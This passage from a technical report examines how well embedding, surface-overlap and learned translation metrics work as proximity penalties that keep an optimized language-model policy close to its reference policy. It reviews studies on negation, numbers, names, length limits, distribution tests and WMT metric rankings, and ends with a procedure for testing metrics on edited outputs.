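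A sentence embedding would probably also change little when roles are swapped, since the same words go into the average and only their contexts differ. The size of this effect varies by model, and a developer can test it. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, generate suitable test sentences by converting a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, editing the graph and turning it back into text. For example, they turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". Both sentences contain the same words, so an embedding model can distinguish them only by word order. In checks of 200 generated pairs, two annotators agreed that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of cases.

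Whether these metrics preserve tone is harder to predict. An insult adds only a few words, and an embedding model trained to pick out a text's partner from random texts would rarely need to detect it. A developer who cares about politeness should test for it separately.

If a policy starts answering English questions in German, the penalty under an embedding metric depends on the embedding model. Multilingual models are trained to place translations close together, so the penalty would be small. A model trained mainly on English, such as all-mpnet-base-v2, may not do this, so the penalty could be larger. BLEU and chrF penalize the switch heavily because the German and English answers share few words or character sequences.

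The penalty for turning a refusal into compliance depends on how the reference policy refuses. If it uses a stock phrase, a compliant answer shares little with the refusal, so both families of metric are likely to impose a large penalty. If the refusal names the request, as in "I can't explain how to pick this lock", an embedding may place it fairly close to an actual explanation of lock picking. Surface-overlap metrics such as BLEU and chrF would still separate these two texts because the explanation uses mostly different words. They impose a small penalty only when the edit is minimal, such as changing "can't" to "can".

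### Reversals under embedding metrics

The most detailed recent evidence on reversals comes from software that does nearly the same job as a proximity penalty. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a drift guard, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The guard raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.96.

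A badly chosen threshold explains part of this failure, since the guard also flagged none of the 15 faithful rewrites. A penalty has no threshold, so how it ranks the rewrites matters more. The penalties for harmful rewrites ranged from 0.0003 to 0.168 and those for faithful ones from 0.007 to 0.131, so the two ranges overlap almost completely.

Frias measured the order with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful rewrite receives a larger penalty than a randomly chosen faithful one, with 0.5 being chance. This is close to how often the penalty ratio exceeds 1, except that the two rewrites may start from different texts. Frias used two sets of texts, the second written in a separate session without access to the first.

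| Kind of harmful rewrite | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

With this embedding model, changing a quantity nearly always incurred a smaller penalty than rewriting the text faithfully. Negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings, incurred the smaller penalty at a rate closer to chance.

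In all 180 comparisons that did not match word overlap, Frias found that reversing an instruction moved its embedding less than restating it. Frias traces this to wording, since people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing most of the words. In the study's texts, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%. To separate wording from meaning, Frias built 80 pairs in which some reversals used quite different words and some faithful versions stayed close to the original. With word overlap matched at the higher level, the two strongest of nine model configurations placed reversals further away than paraphrases, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90.

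The more relevant comparison for a penalty depends on how the candidates differ. In best-of-N, the reference policy writes each candidate separately. For an open-ended question, a wrong answer and a right one may then share no more words than two right answers do, so the matched comparison is more relevant and a strong embedding model could help. When outputs are short or follow a template, candidates often differ in a single word, as in the earlier dosage example, so the unmatched comparison is more relevant. Training could also push a policy towards small edits of its usual answers, because those edits incur the lowest penalty.

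The study is small, with ten pairs for each combination of wording and meaning, labels from a single annotator and one audited system. Its results also suggest that simple repairs may not generalize. A rule that used both cosine and word overlap scored 0.750 on one set of texts but 0.533, close to chance, on a separately written set.

Other tests show that the result depends on the text and the model. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a long sentence that says additional funding "may be available" for grants. Under SONAR, a sentence-embedding model, changing this to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gives 0.98. A regularizer that penalizes one minus similarity would therefore penalize the harmful negation half as much as the harmless rewording.

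Short phrases can give the opposite result because one word makes up more of the text. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compares "No evidence of tumour" with "Evidence of tumour" and reports similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 for three embedding models. The same models score "Stage II cancer" against "Stage 2 cancer" at 0.95, 0.97 and 0.92. Measured as one minus similarity, the distance for removing "No" is about four times the distance for changing the numeral in the first two models, but only half of it in the third. These ratios overstate how well the metrics separate changes in meaning from paraphrases, since most paraphrases are much larger edits than changing a Roman numeral.

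Two other studies found the same weakness. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose embedding models failed to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) compared several sentences using the model GTE-large and found that a reference answer and its negation were the second most similar pair.

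BERTScore relaxes word overlap but keeps its main weakness. When a word is deleted from a text of k tokens, every remaining token can still match itself, so the deletion directly affects only about 1/k of the recall. Replacing the word with its opposite may lower recall even less, because opposites appear in similar contexts and can have similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues found BERTScore more robust than the other metrics they tested on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning. This makes it a better choice than BLEU for detecting changes in word order, but a reversal of meaning may not lower the score more than a paraphrase does.

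### Numbers and names

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 finance questions. Each question had two candidate answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an investor's stake was 20% in one answer and 5% in the other. A model succeeded if it placed the correct answer closer to the question.

Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56% and smaller encoder models 51%. MPNet, the architecture behind all-mpnet-base-v2, scored 51.5% on the original questions. Accuracy also varied with the format of the numbers. NV-Embed-v2 scored 74.2% on numbers such as 0.8 but 49.1% on four-digit integers.

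This test shows that embeddings rarely encode which number satisfies a condition, but it doesn't measure the distance between the embeddings of the two answers. "20%" and "5%" could be far apart even if their embeddings don't encode which is correct. The distance matters more for a penalty, and the only direct evidence about it here is the low AUROC for changed quantities in Frias's audit.

*TabEmbed* (2026) varied a number gradually and scored each value's similarity to a condition such as "Revenue greater than 500". For Qwen3-Embedding, a recent general-purpose model, the correlation between this score and whether the value met the condition was often near zero. The TabEmbed model, which was trained on tables, did much better, so some of the weakness comes from how models are trained.

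Embedding similarity can fall substantially when only names change. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compares 20 versions of each of a set of film and book plot summaries, which differ only in the randomly replaced names of people and countries. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, the average similarity between versions was only 0.77 for films and 0.78 for books. The average for other models ranged from 0.68 to 0.89.

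A penalty of more than 0.2 is larger than the penalty for any of the 56 harmful rewrites in Frias's audit, though the texts and models were different. Manchanda and Shivaswamy treat this sensitivity to names as a bias because they want to measure whether two stories have the same theme. It could be useful in proximity regularization, because an embedding may register a serious error such as a legal assistant naming the wrong defendant. But if a prompt asks for a short story, the penalty would also discourage unusual character names.

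In one example, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. A retelling renames him Jelani and rewords the text, while another version keeps his name but has him track the bird and eat it. In 13 of 14 models, the version in which he eats the bird is more similar to the original than the retelling is. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the similarity is 0.778 for that version and 0.755 for the retelling, a penalty ratio of about 0.9. The name change alone can't explain this result because the retelling also replaced most of the other words.

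One suggestion is to remove names before computing the embedding, which makes the metric better at comparing themes. If the metric were used in a proximity penalty, this would let the model change any name without being penalized.

### Long outputs

Averaging causes a problem in long answers. Suppose that a harmful sentence makes up a share f of an answer's words, that its average vector is as long as the average vector of the rest and at right angles to it, and that adding it doesn't change the vectors of the other words. The cosine between the answer with and without the sentence is then

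(1 − f) / √( (1 − f)² + f² )

If the answer and the harmful sentence each have 15 words, f is 0.5 and adding the sentence moves the answer's embedding by a cosine distance of 0.29. If the answer has 285 words, f is 0.05 and the distance is 0.0014, about 200 times smaller. For a 285-word answer at the centre of the pool, the harmful sentence would raise the penalty by no more than 0.0014β. These figures are only approximate for real embedding models, where each word affects the vectors of the others. But a harmful sentence on the same topic would also be at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the rest of the answer, which reduces the distance further.

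Under BLEU, the penalty for the same addition falls only tenfold, from about 0.5 to 0.05, because it is roughly proportional to f, whereas under averaged embeddings it is roughly proportional to the square of f.

Embedding models also have a maximum input length. The card for all-mpnet-base-v2 gives its limit as 384 word pieces, or around 300 English words, and by default the software discards anything beyond that. The model's settings also contain the number 512, but Tom Aarsen of Sentence Transformers said in *max model size / max seq length* that 384 takes priority. If two answers are identical up to the limit, their similarity is 1 even if one gives dangerous advice after that point, and no value of β will separate them.

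Even within the limit, long answers fall outside the model's training conditions, because Sentence Transformers trained it on sequences of at most 128 tokens and describes it as an encoder for sentences and short paragraphs. BERT, the original basis for BERTScore, has a limit of 512 word pieces. BLEU and chrF have no length limit.

A developer can reduce these problems by splitting outputs into sentences and comparing each one with the sentences in the samples. The penalty could then depend on the worst-matching sentence instead of the average. This would heavily penalize one strange sentence in an answer of any length, but it would also discourage useful points that the samples lack.

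### When preserving wording is useful

Surface overlap is a poor measure of meaning, but sometimes a developer wants to preserve wording. A required safety notice, a fixed refusal or a data format that other software has to read should stay almost exactly as it is. A regularizer based on BLEU or chrF heavily penalizes large departures from the usual length, layout or language, and anyone can trace the penalty to particular strings. Frias similarly suggests using cosine thresholds only to check surface form.

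Surface overlap works best when the reference policy's outputs are very similar. When the samples vary, two good answers may share hardly any four-word sequences. Their BLEU similarity is then close to zero, as it would be between a good answer and a bad one, so the penalty has little influence on which candidate is chosen.

### Comparing whole distributions

Ordinary variation in wording causes fewer problems when a developer compares two sets of outputs instead of scoring one output at a time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this approach to check whether companies that sell access to a language model are serving the model they advertise. A company might have compressed the model to save money or fine-tuned it without telling customers.

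Their test draws outputs from a trusted copy P and from the service Q, then estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average U within P + average U within Q − 2 · average U between P and Q

As before, U is the similarity of two texts. If the two models have the same output distribution, outputs from different models are as similar on average as outputs from the same model, so the three terms cancel. To test whether an estimate is too large to be due to chance, the researchers compare it with estimates made when both sets of outputs come from the trusted copy.

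The MBR objective corresponds only to the last average, so it can't detect a loss of variety. In the earlier example with two equally common and completely dissimilar kinds of answer, a policy that gives only one kind has the same average MBR value as the even split. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 · 0.5 = 0 for the even split, but 0.5 + 1 − 2 · 0.5 = 0.5 for the single kind. MBR and MMD use the same similarity metric here, but MMD detects the loss because it also includes the averages within each policy.

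The choice of U still limits what the test can detect. With cosine similarity, the MMD equals the squared distance between the two policies' average vectors. Two policies with very different outputs can therefore have an MMD of zero if their average vectors are the same.

Gao and colleagues got the best results with a crude measure that counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token. Inserting a word at the start of one output shifts all its later tokens and can eliminate nearly every match, so the measure would be a very poor penalty for single outputs. In the MMD, however, ordinary variation lowers the similarity within each set as well as between the sets, so most of its effect cancels.

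In the main experiments, the test used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of 10 outputs per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real change about three times in four. The changes included compressing the model and watermarking it, which hides a statistical signal in its word choices. The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which barely affects the outputs.

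The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. When the service substituted a different model, the test always detected it, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where power was around 75%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 of them differed from the versions Meta had released.

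A developer could use the same test on a model before and after optimization to check for behaviour changes that the penalty missed. The test can't replace the penalty in best-of-N, because it needs many outputs from both policies and doesn't score individual outputs.

A detected change may also be harmless, since a watermark can trigger the test as easily as a loss of quality. On a set of programming problems, the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between services. Some pairs had a large MMD but similar accuracy because the two models failed in different ways.

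*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It cautions that passing doesn't prove a service is faithful, because the test only covers the outputs it samples. A developer worried about refusals or dosages would need to include prompts that elicit them.

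## Learned metrics and their agreement with human judgment

Word overlap and general-purpose embeddings don't reflect which errors people mind. Learned metrics should do better because they are trained on texts that people have rated. If readers consistently mark down a wrong dose and accept a paraphrase, a network that predicts their ratings should do the same, which would raise its penalty ratio. However, these ratings measure quality, not closeness to the reference policy.

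### How COMET, BLEURT and MetricX-25 compute a score

COMET-22, a version that WMT uses as a baseline, has a multilingual encoder that separately turns its three inputs (the source, the translation and a human translation for comparison) into vectors. If s, h and r are the vectors for the source, the translation and the comparison text, the metric builds the list

[ h, r, h∘r, |h − r|, h∘s, |h − s| ]

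where ∘ multiplies two vectors element by element. A small network then converts the list into one score. Its training data, as Lavie and colleagues describe it, consists mainly of ratings from the WMT tasks of 2017 to 2019. These are direct assessments, in which mostly non-expert raters give each translation a score from 0 to 100.

BLEURT processes the comparison text and the candidate together, without the source, so the vector for a word in one text can depend on the words in the other. Its developers trained it first on artificially altered sentences and then on human ratings.

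MetricX-25 also processes its texts together, but it starts from a much larger model. Juraska and colleagues took the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, averaged its output vectors and added a layer that predicts a single number. The input contains the names of the two languages, the source, the translation and, when there is one, a human translation. They trained the model first on direct assessments, then on a mix of these and error counts from professional translators. A label in the input marks which kind of score to predict, so one network can learn both. They also added artificial bad examples, such as fluent translations of the wrong text, because real systems rarely make such errors.

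The raw output of MetricX-25 is a predicted error total, which is zero for a perfect translation and can exceed 25 for long, bad ones. Lower is therefore better, as with a loss, while COMET and BLEURT scores rise with quality.

The designs also differ in how much computation they need for the MBR objective. With 128 samples, there are 16,384 ordered pairs, counting each text paired with itself. COMET can encode each sample once and run only the small network on each pair, while BLEURT and MetricX-25 have to run the full model on every pair.

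### How LLM judges differ

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate text. The WMT25 organizers gave 12 such models a fixed prompt, with no example ratings or extra training. Some teams used more elaborate procedures. In one submission, Gemma 3 rated seven aspects of a translation, such as completeness and fluency, before giving an overall score. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, introduces a judge called TransRubric that lists each problem with its type and severity before scoring the translation from 0 to 100.

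A judge can give a different score each time it runs. When Tencent's team had a judge score 651 translations ten times each, the standard deviation of a translation's scores averaged 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for ten human annotators scoring the same translations. Averaging over many samples, as the MBR objective does, would remove much of the judge's random variation but none of its consistent errors.

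Unlike with a trained metric, a developer can also rewrite an LLM judge's prompt to ask whether two answers recommend the same action, which is closer to what a proximity penalty needs. But WMT does not test prompts of this kind. Its LLM judges rate quality, and most of them, like COMETKiwi, receive only the source and the translation.

### Why a learned metric is not a distance

A distance is zero between a text and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. Training a metric on quality ratings does not enforce any of these properties.

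Swapping the translation and the comparison text can change COMET's score. The swap leaves h∘r and |h − r| unchanged, but the last two entries in COMET's list of vectors then compare the source with a different text. Developers who want a metric to be consistent under swapping have to train for it. *PEAR* (Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, 2026) introduces a metric that takes a source and two translations and predicts how much better one translation is than the other. Its training includes a term that encourages the prediction to change sign when the two translations swap places. Even with perfect consistency, PEAR's output would not be a distance, because two completely different translations of equal quality should get a difference of zero.

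A learned metric can also rate a different text as more similar to a given text than an identical copy is. If a translation omits half of the source, comparing it with an identical copy makes |h − r| zero, but h and s still reflect the omission. A complete translation could therefore score higher against the faulty one than an identical copy would. Jinnai and colleagues note that wmt20-comet-da, the COMET version in their translation experiments, uses the source text as an input.

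To see what this does to a proximity term, suppose that the metric's score is the sum of a quality part q and a similarity part s:

U(y, y′) = q(x, y) + s(y, y′)

The quality part is the same in every comparison, so averaging over the samples leaves it intact. Best-of-N with the MBR objective then selects the output with the highest value of

R(x, y) + β · q(x, y) + β · (1/N) · Σ s(y, y′)

The middle term is a second reward with weight β and doesn't depend on the reference policy. The same split holds for the Wasserstein distance between whole policies, because q depends only on where each move of probability starts, so it contributes the same amount to every transport plan.

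The second reward can reverse the effect of the penalty. If quality makes up 70% of the score and similarity 30%, and all the samples are identical with a quality of 0.6, a typical output scores 0.7 · 0.6 + 0.3 · 1 = 0.72. An output with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.78. The proximity term then favours the output that departs from the reference policy, and raising β favours it more.

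Real metrics do not split so neatly, but some evidence suggests that quality dominates. Juraska and colleagues tested the same MetricX-25 model with and without a human translation in its input as a comparison text. With it, segment-level accuracy was 55.5% for English–German and 57.7% for Japanese–Chinese. Without it, accuracy fell to 54.8% and 56.7%, but rose slightly for English–Spanish. The source and the translation being scored are therefore enough for nearly all of the model's agreement with people. This means that training for accuracy does little to make the network rely on the comparison text, though the text could still affect the score substantially, since two quite different scores can be equally accurate. The professional translators who supplied the error counts also worked without a comparison text.

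A second reward may still be useful. If its errors differ from those of the proxy reward, a bad output has to score well on both to be selected. This protection comes from having two rewards, and it disappears wherever they share an error. Optimization can also exploit errors in the learned metric. BLEURT does not take the source as input, which removes one way for quality to affect the score, but the score can still depend on how fluent the candidate is.

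### How researchers measure agreement

The most detailed human ratings come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an error-based scoring method that WMT25 used for two language pairs. Professional translators give each error a category, such as accuracy or fluency.

At the system level, researchers average the scores of each translation system and look at pairs of systems. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order. WMT now uses a refinement called soft pairwise accuracy, which also takes account of certainty:

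SPA = average over pairs of systems of  1 − | p(human) − p(metric) |

Each p comes from a statistical test of whether one system is better than the other. If the human scores leave almost no doubt (p = 0.01) and the metric's scores favor neither system (p = 0.50), the pair counts as 0.51.

At the segment level, researchers compare translations of the same source text. Human scores often tie, while the scores of a neural network almost never do, so the 2024 and 2025 tasks used a form of accuracy that gives credit for ties:

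accuracy = (pairs in the right order + ties correctly identified) / all pairs

Two translations count as tied if their metric scores differ by less than a threshold, which the researchers choose to maximize the metric's accuracy. If three translations have human scores of 90, 90 and 60 and metric scores of 0.84, 0.83 and 0.70, the metric gets two of the three pairs right without a threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, it gets all three right.

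Segment-level accuracies, which matter more for a proximity penalty, are often only around 55%, but people don't agree closely either. In Tencent's test, the ten annotators picked the translation that experts preferred in 54.7% of pairs on average, and TransRubric did so in 59.9%. The annotators did worse despite having an advantage, because the experts' scores were revisions of the annotators' own.

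### Results from 2022 to 2026

The title of the 2022 WMT metrics task report included the phrase "stop using BLEU" and described neural metrics as better and more robust. The 2024 results for English–German also favored neural metrics. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) lists segment-level accuracies of 0.532 for MetricX-24, 0.486 for BLEURT, 0.482 for COMET-22 and 0.431 for BLEU. BLEU's accuracy was barely above the 0.429 that a metric would have scored by calling every pair a tie.

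The 2025 results broke this pattern. Large LLMs did best at the system level, but at the segment level, older metrics that compare a translation with a human one outperformed both the LLMs and the learned metrics. The table gives the 2025 averages from Lavie and colleagues for the 14 language pairs with human translations. The 2026 averages cover eight pairs and come from the organizers' findings, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces, and YiSi-1 is an embedding metric similar to BERTScore that gives rare words more weight.

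| Metric | 2025 system level | 2025 segment level | 2026 system level | 2026 segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 | – | – |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| MetricX-25, with human translation | 0.727 | 0.539 | – | – |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
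| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |

The segment-level columns use different measures, so only the order within each year is informative. In 2025, YiSi-1 led COMET-22 by about two pairs in a hundred, much less than either metric's lead over Claude 4.

Lavie and colleagues found the 2025 reversal surprising and did not fully explain it. They note that the source texts were harder and longer than before, with fewer per language pair, and that the languages were more varied. They also checked, only at the system level, whether some translation systems had been optimized for the metrics. Excluding the systems most likely to have been raised COMET-22 from 0.709 to 0.770 and left chrF almost unchanged at 0.786, which closed most of the gap between the two.

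The choice of texts may also have helped chrF. To save effort, the organizers had people rate only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This would have removed many of the texts for which chrF provided the least basis for ranking the translations.

Tied scores could explain part of the LLMs' weak segment-level results. LLM judges tend to give round numbers, so two translations may both receive 85 even when people prefer one. The threshold can turn small differences into ties, but it can't separate scores that are already equal.

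In 2026, LLM judges led at both levels. The models were newer, and the segment-level measure had changed to one that takes the size of differences into account. According to WMT (2026), human raters now saw three translations side by side, and the comparison texts, previously written from scratch, were machine translations that people had edited or software had selected. The table covers the eight language pairs that WMT prioritized, which range from Czech–German to English–Northern Sámi.

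Not all LLM judges ranked high. One built on Llama 3.3 scored 0.510 at the segment level, well below chrF. TransRubric, which used a Gemini model with Tencent's rubric, scored 0.744, only slightly above the 0.736 of the submission that used the same model without the rubric.

The leading LLM judges in the 2026 results did not use a comparison text, which is the most important detail for someone choosing a proximity metric. Their scores show that they can recognize a good translation, but not whether they can measure how close two outputs are. Among the metrics in the table that do compare texts, COMET-22 was narrowly ahead of chrF at the segment level, and BERTScore was well behind both.

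### Disputes over the rankings

Perrella and colleagues (2024) designed sentinel metrics to expose flaws in how researchers rank metrics. A sentinel lacks information it would need to evaluate translations properly. One version takes only the translation as input, so it cannot measure whether the translation is related to the source. In the 2024 English–German results, it ranked sixth out of 26 metrics with a segment-level accuracy of 0.517, ahead of BLEURT and COMET-22. In 2025, it scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1.

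If the sentinel were used as the similarity metric in proximity regularization, an output would get the same score whatever sample it was compared with. The proximity term would then be a second reward, even though the sentinel outranked several metrics that do compare texts.

Dilanni and Deutsch argue that the accuracy measure is at fault because it counts every correctly ordered pair equally, however small the difference in quality. They propose pairwise difference Pearson (PDP), which WMT adopted for its 2026 segment-level results. For each pair of translations of the same text, PDP takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores, then computes the correlation between these differences across all the texts.

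Suppose that human scores differ by 1, 1 and 25 points in three pairs of translations. Metric A gives differences of 1, 1 and −25, and metric B gives −1, −1 and 25. A has the higher accuracy because it orders two pairs correctly and B orders only one. But A reverses the only pair with a large difference, so its PDP is −0.99, compared with 0.99 for B.

Under PDP, the translation-only sentinel fell from sixth place to sixteenth. PDP also ranked human raters more sensibly. When Dilanni and Deutsch treated two further rounds of human annotation as metrics, PDP placed them first and second on the 2023 English–German data, while the accuracy measure placed them fifth and eighth. However, a single extreme score can distort PDP.

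PDP is the more relevant of the two measures for a proximity penalty. The penalty is added to a reward, so the size of each difference affects which output scores highest. A metric would do well on accuracy if it ordered every pair correctly, but it would protect poorly against fatal errors if it penalized them only slightly more than typos.

Researchers also disagree about which kinds of error the rankings favour. Adequacy is how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source, and fluency is how natural and grammatical it is. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) examined five sets of MQM ratings from 2023 and 2024. In 26% to 33% of pairs of translation systems, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent. The overall human ranking favoured the more adequate system in 86% of these pairs, partly because the systems tested differed more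 in adequacy than in fluency.

To see how much this affected the metrics' ranks, they created artificial systems with a more even balance. For each source text, the first system received the most adequate translation, the second received the next most adequate, and so on. They built another group the same way for fluency. On the original data, a large version of COMETKiwi ranked first of 13 metrics by pairwise accuracy, and a version of MetricX that the researchers had trained themselves ranked seventh. On the rebalanced data, COMETKiwi dropped to seventh and MetricX rose to third.

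Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that these artificial systems are unlike any real ones. They instead keep the real systems and weight some more heavily than others until the balance reaches a chosen level. With this method, the ranking of several MetricX and COMET variants changed repeatedly on the 2023 Chinese–English data but hardly at all on the 2024 English–German data. They also found that leaving out systems at random can change the rankings, mostly for reasons unrelated to adequacy and fluency. A small lead in one year's results is therefore a weak reason to choose a metric.

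The balance matters because developers may want to preserve different things. The developer of a legal assistant mainly needs to preserve the meaning of its outputs, and the standard ranking of metrics suits that purpose fairly well. The ranking is less useful to a developer who wants to preserve a model's style, because it gives metrics little credit for detecting differences in how a text reads.

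### Applying the rankings to a proximity penalty

Two outputs can be equally good and still say very different things. Suppose the reference policy always advises people with chest pain to call a doctor, and the optimized policy explains the likely causes instead. Raters might give both answers the same helpfulness score. Such ratings would not train a metric to place the answers far apart, even if the developer wants to prevent exactly this change.

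Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs whose human reference translations ranked high with pairs whose references ranked low. On the pairs with worse references, system-level agreement with human judgment was lower by 0.14 to 0.16 for the surface-overlap and embedding metrics, but by only 0.04 for COMET-22. Dependence on the quality of the reference is a defect in a quality metric but closer to a requirement for a proximity metric, because a score that ignores flaws in the reference isn't measuring closeness to it.

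Rare failures also barely affect a metric's average accuracy. If a metric always misses changed doses and these make up 1% of the test pairs, correcting the fault would raise its accuracy by at most one percentage point. That is less than the gap between BERTScore and COMET-22 in 2025, so a metric could rank first and still have this fault.

Lavie and colleagues directly tested how well each metric detects rare failures. They used six languages with a notable share of catastrophic translations, meaning those that people had scored below 10 out of 100. Many of these translations were in the wrong language, dialect or script. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of catastrophic translations detected with the share of flagged translations that were in fact catastrophic. Averaged over the six languages, F1 was 58% for a second human annotator, 49% for Claude 4, 38% for COMET-22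 and 33% for chrF. Claude 4 did best among the automatic raters on this test, even though its segment-level accuracy was far below that of chrF.

Open-ended answers pose a further problem because learned metrics are trained almost entirely on translations. If a developer gives COMET an instruction as the source and an answer as the translation, comparing the two no longer means what it did in training. Lavie and colleagues note that trained metrics do worse in unfamiliar domains even within translation.

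There are still good reasons to use the rankings. No one has collected comparable human judgments of whether two model outputs show the same behaviour, so the alternative is often to choose a metric by intuition. In many tasks, such as summarizing a document or extracting facts from a report, the input also determines most of what a good output contains, as it does in translation. If the reference policy is usually right on such a task, an output that differs in meaning from most of the policy's samples is probably wrong, so a metric that detects errors will also detect many harmful departures.

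Learned metrics have a measurable advantage here. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues compared translations of the same text that had equal fluency scores but different adequacy scores, scaling the results so that metrics with different ranges were comparable. Sensitivity to adequacy was 0.59 for COMET-22, 0.38 for BLEU and 0.15 for chrF. Much of the variation in chrF therefore comes from something other than errors in meaning, most likely word choice. On ordinary translation errors, COMET-22 should have a better penalty ratio than chrF, although it is less dependable on numbers and names.

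A developer can also rely less on translation data by collecting some human judgments for the actual task. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combines a small set of human ratings with a large set of metric scores to compare two systems. The human ratings correct the metric's average bias, and the metric scores reduce the number of ratings needed. The fraction of ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric differences, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%. This method can compare an optimized policy with the reference policy after optimization, but it can't correct the penalty, which applies to each output without a human rating.

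The rankings are more useful for rejecting metrics than for choosing among the best ones. A metric that often fails to identify the better of two translations, even with a professional translation for comparison, is unlikely to detect harmful changes when the only comparison is another sample from the model. A single good result is less reliable evidence, since COMETKiwi ranked high in one study but low in the WMT tables. A metric that does well over several years and under both accuracy and PDP is a reasonable candidate for tests on the specific changes the developer wants to prevent.

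## Testing a metric with edited outputs

A developer can measure a metric's penalty ratio before optimizing anything. This only requires real outputs, some careful editing and the metric itself.

### The procedure

1. List the behaviours that must survive optimization and those that are free to change. For a medical assistant, doses, warnings and refusals might have to survive, while word order and sentence length could vary. Tone could go on either list.
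2. Draw outputs from the reference policy for real prompts. The cost of an edit depends on length and format, so invented sentences can give misleading results.
3. Make two new versions of each output. One contains a single harmful edit, and the other rewords the text without touching anything that must survive.
4. Score both versions against the original, with the same settings as in the penalty, and turn the scores into costs.
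5. Divide the cost of the harmful edit by the cost of the paraphrase.
6. Group the results by kind of edit. Where the ratio is below 1, reject the metric or repair it.

Suppose an output reads "Do not take more than 50 mg a day" and the harmful edit drops "Do not". The edited text has seven words, all of them among the original's nine, so word-overlap F1 is 2 · 7 / (7 + 9) = 0.875 and the penalty is 0.125. The paraphrase "Keep the daily dose at or below 50 mg" has a penalty of 0.778. The penalty ratio is 0.125 / 0.778 = 0.16, so the metric fails by about as much as it did with the tenfold dose.

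BLEU also fails this test. Every run of words in the edited text occurs in the original, so all four n-gram precisions are 1 and only the brevity penalty lowers the score, to 0.75. The paraphrase shares no run of three words with the original, so it scores 0. Subtracting each score from 1 gives distances of 0.25 for the edited text and 1 for the paraphrase, a ratio of 0.25.

The choice of paraphrase can determine whether a metric passes. "Do not take more than 50 mg per day" changes only one word and is penalized 0.111 under word overlap, which raises the ratio to 1.13, so the metric passes. Paraphrases should therefore differ from the original as much as the reference policy's own outputs differ from one another. One source is another sample for the same prompt that people judge to be equivalent.

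Learned metrics need an adjustment because they may give the original less than a perfect score even against itself. The developer can instead compute each version's MBR value over a pool of samples and measure how far it falls below the original's, which is also closer to what the penalty does. With four copies of the original and one of the paraphrase in the pool, word overlap gives MBR values of 0.844 for the original, 0.750 for the version without "Do not" and 0.378 for the paraphrase. The drop from removing "Do not" is 0.20 times the drop from paraphrasing, close to the ratio of 0.16 from the direct comparison.

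A ratio can become very large when the metric barely penalizes a paraphrase, so an average over many pairs can hide failures. The share of pairs with a ratio above 1 is easier to interpret, but it is still uncertain in a small test. If a metric passes on all of 30 randomly chosen pairs, its true failure rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence).

### Finding COMET's blind spots with MBR decoding

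In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for weaknesses in metrics by selecting outputs with a metric alone. They trained one model to translate from English to German and another for the reverse, and drew 100 translations of each of about 2,000 news sentences. For each sentence, they selected the translation with the highest MBR value, which is the same as regularized best-of-N with a β so large that the proxy reward has no effect. They repeated the selection with BLEU, chrF++ (chrF plus whole-word matches) and two versions of COMET.

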